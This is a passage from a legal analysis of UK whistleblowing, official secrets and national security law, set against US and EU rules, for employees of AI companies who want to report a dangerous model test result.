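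Section 43J of the 1996 Act makes any agreement void so far as it stops a worker from making a protected disclosure, so an AI company could not enforce a confidentiality clause against such a disclosure. The section covers only agreements, but a duty of confidence can also arise from the circumstances in which someone receives a secret. A worker sued for breaching that duty would need the public interest defence.

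The Act sets stricter conditions as the recipient gets further from the company:

- **Employer or lawyer.** The worker can tell her employer or ask a lawyer for advice without meeting further conditions.
- **Listed authority.** She must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and that the matter falls within the authority's responsibilities. Members of Parliament are on the list.
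- **Anyone else, including a newspaper.** She must also act reasonably and not for personal gain. Normally she must have told her employer or a listed authority first, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. She can skip that step if the problem is exceptionally serious.

The Act protects disclosures but not necessarily the methods people use to gather evidence. In *Bolton School v. Evans* (2006), a teacher who thought his school's new computer network was insecure broke into it to prove the point and then told the headmaster. The school gave him a warning, and the Court of Appeal held that the warning was for the break-in, which the Act did not protect, and not for the disclosure. EU law gives more protection to an employee who breaks an internal rule to obtain evidence, as long as she commits no crime.

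A disclosure does not qualify if the worker commits an offence by making it. Parliament therefore let workers override their employers' secrecy clauses but not criminal secrecy laws.

### Official secrets

The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for Crown servants, such as civil servants and soldiers, and for government contractors to disclose certain information without authority. This includes information about defence, international relations, crime, and security and intelligence. For most people the disclosure must be damaging, but members of the intelligence services commit an offence by revealing anything about their work. The maximum sentence for the main offences is two years in prison.

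David Shayler left MI5, the domestic security service, in 1996 and gave classified documents to *The Mail on Sunday* the following year, saying he wanted to expose misconduct and incompetence. In *R v. Shayler* (2002), the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the Act gave him no public interest defence. The judges thought this was compatible with freedom of expression because he could have taken his concerns to several senior officials or asked for permission to publish, and a court could have reviewed a refusal. A jury convicted him, and he was sentenced to six months in prison.

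The ruling predates the Strasbourg court's main whistleblower cases, so a defendant today could cite *Guja*, *Bucur* and *Halet* to argue that judges should weigh the public interest in what she revealed. British courts must take those judgments into account, but *Shayler* still binds lower courts until the Supreme Court or Parliament changes the rule. In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended a public interest defence and an independent commissioner to investigate concerns. Parliament included neither in the National Security Act 2023.

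These laws matter to AI companies because the UK AI Security Institute, whose staff are civil servants, tests their unreleased models. The 1989 Act does not cover every commercial secret the institute holds. A description of a model's architecture might fall outside all its categories, and the company would then have to rely on the law of confidence and civil service discipline. But the Act does cover disclosures by officials that are likely to result in a crime, so an official who published prompts that help people build weapons could be prosecuted even if no one had classified the test.

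Employees of an AI company that works for the British government may count as government contractors, so the Act can apply to what they learn on that work. It does not apply to an ordinary employee who gives the institute her own company's test report. If someone later requests the report under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, the institute can refuse when releasing it would be a breach of confidence for which the company could sue. The company could not win that suit against a valid public interest defence, so *Lion Laboratories* can influence the institute's decision too.

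The National Security Act 2023 made it an offence to obtain or disclose a trade secret without authority where there is a link to a foreign power, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. A separate offence covering information restricted to protect national security carries up to life imprisonment, but it requires a purpose harmful to the United Kingdom, which the trade secret offence does not. The trade secret offence is most obviously aimed at an official or employee who sells a developer's secrets to a foreign intelligence service.

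The wording may reach further, because a link to a foreign power can exist if the person acts in collaboration with a foreign government or with its agreement. A London employee who arranged to send a trade secret to a friendly foreign regulator might therefore commit the offence, even if she only wanted to report a danger. A prosecution seems unlikely, partly because the Attorney General would have to approve it. She would still be safer describing the danger and leaving the regulator to ask the company or the British government for the report.

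### The test report in Dublin and London

Suppose the company with the dangerous test result has offices in San Francisco, Dublin and London, and an employee in each office wants to report the result. The table compares the American immunity with the European and British rules.

| | US trade secret immunity | EU rules | UK law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Solely to report or investigate a suspected violation | Reasonable grounds to believe the information true and the disclosure necessary; the Trade Secrets Directive also asks whether she meant to protect the public | Reasonable belief that the disclosure is in the public interest |
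| Recipients | A lawyer or an American official in confidence, or a court under seal | The company, a national authority or the AI Office; the public in an emergency or after inaction | The company, a lawyer or a listed authority; anyone else if she meets stricter conditions |
| Must the conduct be unlawful? | She must suspect that it is | It must breach EU law or defeat its purpose, but the Trade Secrets Directive and *Halet* can cover lawful misconduct | No, a danger to health or safety is enough |
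| What it blocks | Trade secret claims and prosecutions | Nearly all claims over the report, and retaliation | Secrecy clauses and retaliation; judges decide claims for breach of confidence |

The employee in Dublin is in the strongest position. She can send the result to the AI Office as a suspected breach of the AI Act, and the company may not dismiss her for it or sue her for revealing a secret. Her motives should not matter much, since the Whistleblower Directive has no motive test. If the release is imminent, she can also warn the public, which the US immunity never covers. But she has to be more careful than an American about how much she discloses, because EU law protects only what she reasonably thought necessary. The wording of the US immunity does not limit how much an employee may give an official in confidence.

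The employee in London does not have to find a law that the company has broken. Finding an official to tell is harder, because no listed authority appears to have general responsibility for AI. She could tell a member of Parliament. The AI Security Institute has the expertise but does not appear to be on the list, so to disclose to it she would have to meet the conditions for other recipients. She should first raise the problem with her managers, even though they have read the report, and then show that going to the institute was reasonable.

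She might also be able to tell METR. British law does not limit the last group of recipients to officials or the press, and a tribunal could find it reasonable for her to consult an independent expert in confidence about a grave danger. Neither the American immunity nor the Whistleblower Directive offers that option. Tribunals do not seem to have ruled on such a case, and it would be risky if the company had already asked a suitable authority to look at the result.

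Her colleague in San Francisco has narrower but in one respect more predictable protection. Before confidentially reporting suspected deception to California's attorney general, she can check her position against a short statute. Halet gave his documents to a journalist in 2012, and the Grand Chamber did not rule that he had been within his rights until 2023. By then he had lost his job, and several courts had disagreed about how to weigh the same 16 documents.
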